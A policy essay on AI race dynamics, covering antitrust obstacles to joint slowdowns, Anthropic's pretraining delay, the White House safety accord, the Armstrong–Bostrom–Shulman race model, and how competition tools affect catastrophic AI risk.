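A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 62 instead of 44 if B slows down, and 20 instead of 2 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 20, when each could have had 44 if both had slowed down. Either company would sign an agreement to slow down but would break it if nobody could tell, so each needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

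Racing brings a company an extra $30 billion in profit but raises the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, an expected loss to the company of $12 billion, so the net gain is $18 billion. Slowing down would be the better choice if the penalty for racing were more than $18 billion and detection were certain, or if the penalty were more than $36 billion and the chance of detection were 50 percent. Even without a penalty, a company would slow down if it stood to lose more than $750 billion in a catastrophe, because 4 percent of $750 billion is $30 billion, the extra profit from racing.

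The rest of the world has much more at stake than the two companies. If a catastrophe would cost other people $100 trillion, their expected losses are $8 trillion higher when both companies race than when both slow down. The two companies' own expected losses rise by only $48 billion.

Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so if one breaks an agreement, the others may not trust it next time. Companies may also gain from being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become interested in it too. If a reputation for safety were worth more than $18 billion to each company in the example, both would slow down without an agreement. Amodei's evidence is his experience of hiring, and he has an interest in the conclusion.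 His call for joint limits also suggests that he doesn't think reputation is enough.

### Why a joint slowdown can be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, because competitors that produce less can charge more.

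Suppose three AI companies plan to release better models in March and agree to delay them until September. For those six months, customers keep paying for the older models, and no company has to fear losing customers to a rival. A cartel that only wanted to protect its profits could sign the same agreement.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A judge might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't customers, but companies can't count on that.

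Courts and regulators have good reason to be wary when rival companies say they are cooperating in the public interest. American carmakers said this about their joint programme on pollution controls, but in 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to delay installing the controls. The companies settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is designed. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the risk is higher but a defence is possible.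 A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk, because the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, notification and punishment for cheating, are also the evidence a prosecutor would need.

Companies would also risk triple damages in private lawsuits, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. The uncertainty alone may discourage companies from cooperating even in ways that courts would allow.

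### Legal routes to a slowdown

Congress could order developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. Companies can also lobby together for such a law without violating antitrust rules. But he thinks a law is the least likely route in the near term.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told them to focus mainly on whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation.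 An agreement to develop AI more slowly does both on its face, so Mercatus's argument gives it little support, even though Mercatus generally favours collaboration. A favourable letter also wouldn't bind states or private plaintiffs.

Most specialists seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), nearly all of the antitrust experts who were asked opposed a special law. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh lost competition against safety, because the agencies have no expertise in safety and might next have to weigh every other social goal.

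*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, in a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July to protect AI companies that share information about threats. The bill would help a company warn its rivals about a new kind of attack, but wouldn't cover an agreement to delay a model.

If Congress did allow joint pauses, it could make them harder to abuse by limiting the permission to models that fail a published test, letting an outside body decide when work resumes, forbidding discussion of prices or customers, and setting an expiry date. A pause on those terms would be of little use to a cartel, but companies that only want safety should be willing to accept them.

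### What companies did by December

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic made the decision alone, without waiting for permission, so it took little antitrust risk.

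Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) suggests that six more generations of models could follow. In that case, the voluntary waits would total 84 days and the legally required waits 360 to 540 days. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers can keep using older models while they wait.

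In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called these steps an improvement but far too small. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require a deal with China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

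Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. Many things affect a share price, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a serious loss. That could mean caution hurts a company less than the payoff table suggests, or that investors agreed with Lifland that this delay was too small to matter.

The American government chose voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives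 their reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the government's AI task force to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing these deadlines.

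The accord would improve the flow of information inside each company, which helps more when directors don't know about a danger than when they know and carry on. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord and can also replace the directors who would sit on the oversight committee. Even the European Union's audits of large platforms, which are backed by fines, have not yet solved Meta's problem with scam advertisements. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues that leaving decisions to AI laboratories is not enough.

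### Does the number of competitors matter?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known mathematical model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

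A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. In the simplest case, teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. If there are *n* teams, each then settles on

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), or 1 if that figure is above 1

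The formula comes from the trade-off each team faces. A small cut in safety makes a team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which in an even contest happens one time in *n*. With more teams, the added danger therefore matters less to each team, while the gain from beating a rival stays the same. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* = 2.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
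|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |

These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, whereas real companies release similar AI models months apart. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety research also makes AI models more useful. Its teams can't learn from small accidents, make agreements or obey a regulator. If a law required every team to set *s* at 0.9, the chance of disaster in the model would be 10 percent however many teams there were.

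A less intuitive result is that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's skills. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take risks, and the leader then has to cut safety to stay ahead. A transparency rule that requires companies to publish test results on each unfinished model's capabilities could therefore intensify a race, while one that requires them to report safety failures to a regulator would not.

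### Which platform tools would also reduce danger from AI

| Tool | Likely effect on danger from advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Independent audits and access for assessors | Lower, if someone can act on the findings |
| Liability for harm | Lower for limited accidents, weak for catastrophes |
| Whistleblower protection | Lower |
| Browser choice, app-store rules, messaging interoperability | Almost none |
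| Limits on tracking and on teenagers' screen time | Almost none |
| Equal votes for shareholders | Unclear |
| Separating AI companies from cloud or chip companies | Unclear, possibly slower progress |
| Splitting one AI developer into several | Possibly higher |
| Forcing a company to hand over model weights | Higher |

Audits have the most direct effect, but they depend on the auditor's authority and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a government evaluation before each release. The evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If five companies each released four models a year and a team needed six weeks per model, one team could evaluate about eight of the 20 models, and evaluating them all would take three teams.

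Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. The same company could pay in full for a $5 billion cyberattack by its AI agents. Liability therefore works best on smaller accidents, though preventing those may also prevent larger ones with the same cause. Liability also requires someone to bring cases. Butterick argues that existing American laws against computer crime could already apply to AI companies, but that federal law enforcement is unwilling to charge them.

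He makes a related point about proposals to investigate AI accidents the way governments investigate plane crashes. American crash investigators can recommend changes, but a separate aviation regulator imposes and enforces the rules. An AI investigator without such a regulator would have little influence.

Whistleblower protection suits an industry where outsiders can't see most of the work. Coxon posted his opinion of two companies on social media but could not prove it there. A protected channel would let an employee send a regulator the test results behind such a warning.

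Most rules that make digital markets fairer would hardly affect advanced AI. An iPhone owner who switches to Firefox has no influence on how Google trains its models. Equal votes for shareholders could help or harm safety. They would remove Zuckerberg's veto over safety measures at Meta's AI laboratory, but in the race example, investors who hold shares only in A still want A to race.

The effect of a break-up depends on what the government separates. Splitting one AI developer into two would add a competitor, which raises the risk in the model. Making Google sell its advertising exchange would not change the number of AI developers. In *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, the AI Now Institute suggests barring chip designers from investing in AI developers, and barring AI developers from related markets. Less money from chip designers could slow the race, so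 this form of separation might help safety even though its purpose is fairer competition.

Forced access carries the clearest danger if it means handing over a model's weights. A rival could remove the safeguards, a thief would have one more place to steal from, and nobody can recall copies once they spread. Butterick adds that freely available models are probably already powerful enough for motivated users to do widespread damage, so the added risk comes mainly from the newest models. A government can avoid most of this risk by letting approved researchers test a model on the company's computers.

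### Concentration as a danger in itself

If more competitors mean more danger, a government might conclude that it should let AI development concentrate in one or two companies. The AI Now Institute and other critics of large technology firms object that a company that alone controlled the most capable AI could charge what it liked, and might become too important for any government to punish. Karpf's question about who sets the pace would also become harder to answer, because the regulator would depend on the company for information and technology.

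Concentration also removes some safety checks. If every hospital and bank runs the same model, they all share its faults, whereas different models would fail in different ways. Employees who object have more freedom when they can work elsewhere, as Coxon did when he moved between OpenAI and Anthropic. That freedom can also help a chief executive, as it did in 2023, when OpenAI employees threatened to leave and the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman failed.

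The race model leaves most of this out. It counts a safe victory as a good outcome for the winner but doesn't include what the winner then does to everyone else. It represents fear of what a winner might do only through enmity, since teams that expect a rival to abuse its victory will take greater risks to keep that rival from winning.

That suggests antitrust law and other public controls could reduce both dangers. If they limited what the winner could do with its power, losing would be less frightening and enmity (*e*) would fall. In the model with five teams, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent, even though the number of teams stays the same. The rules would have to be credible before the race ended, because a company that had already won might be able to ignore them.
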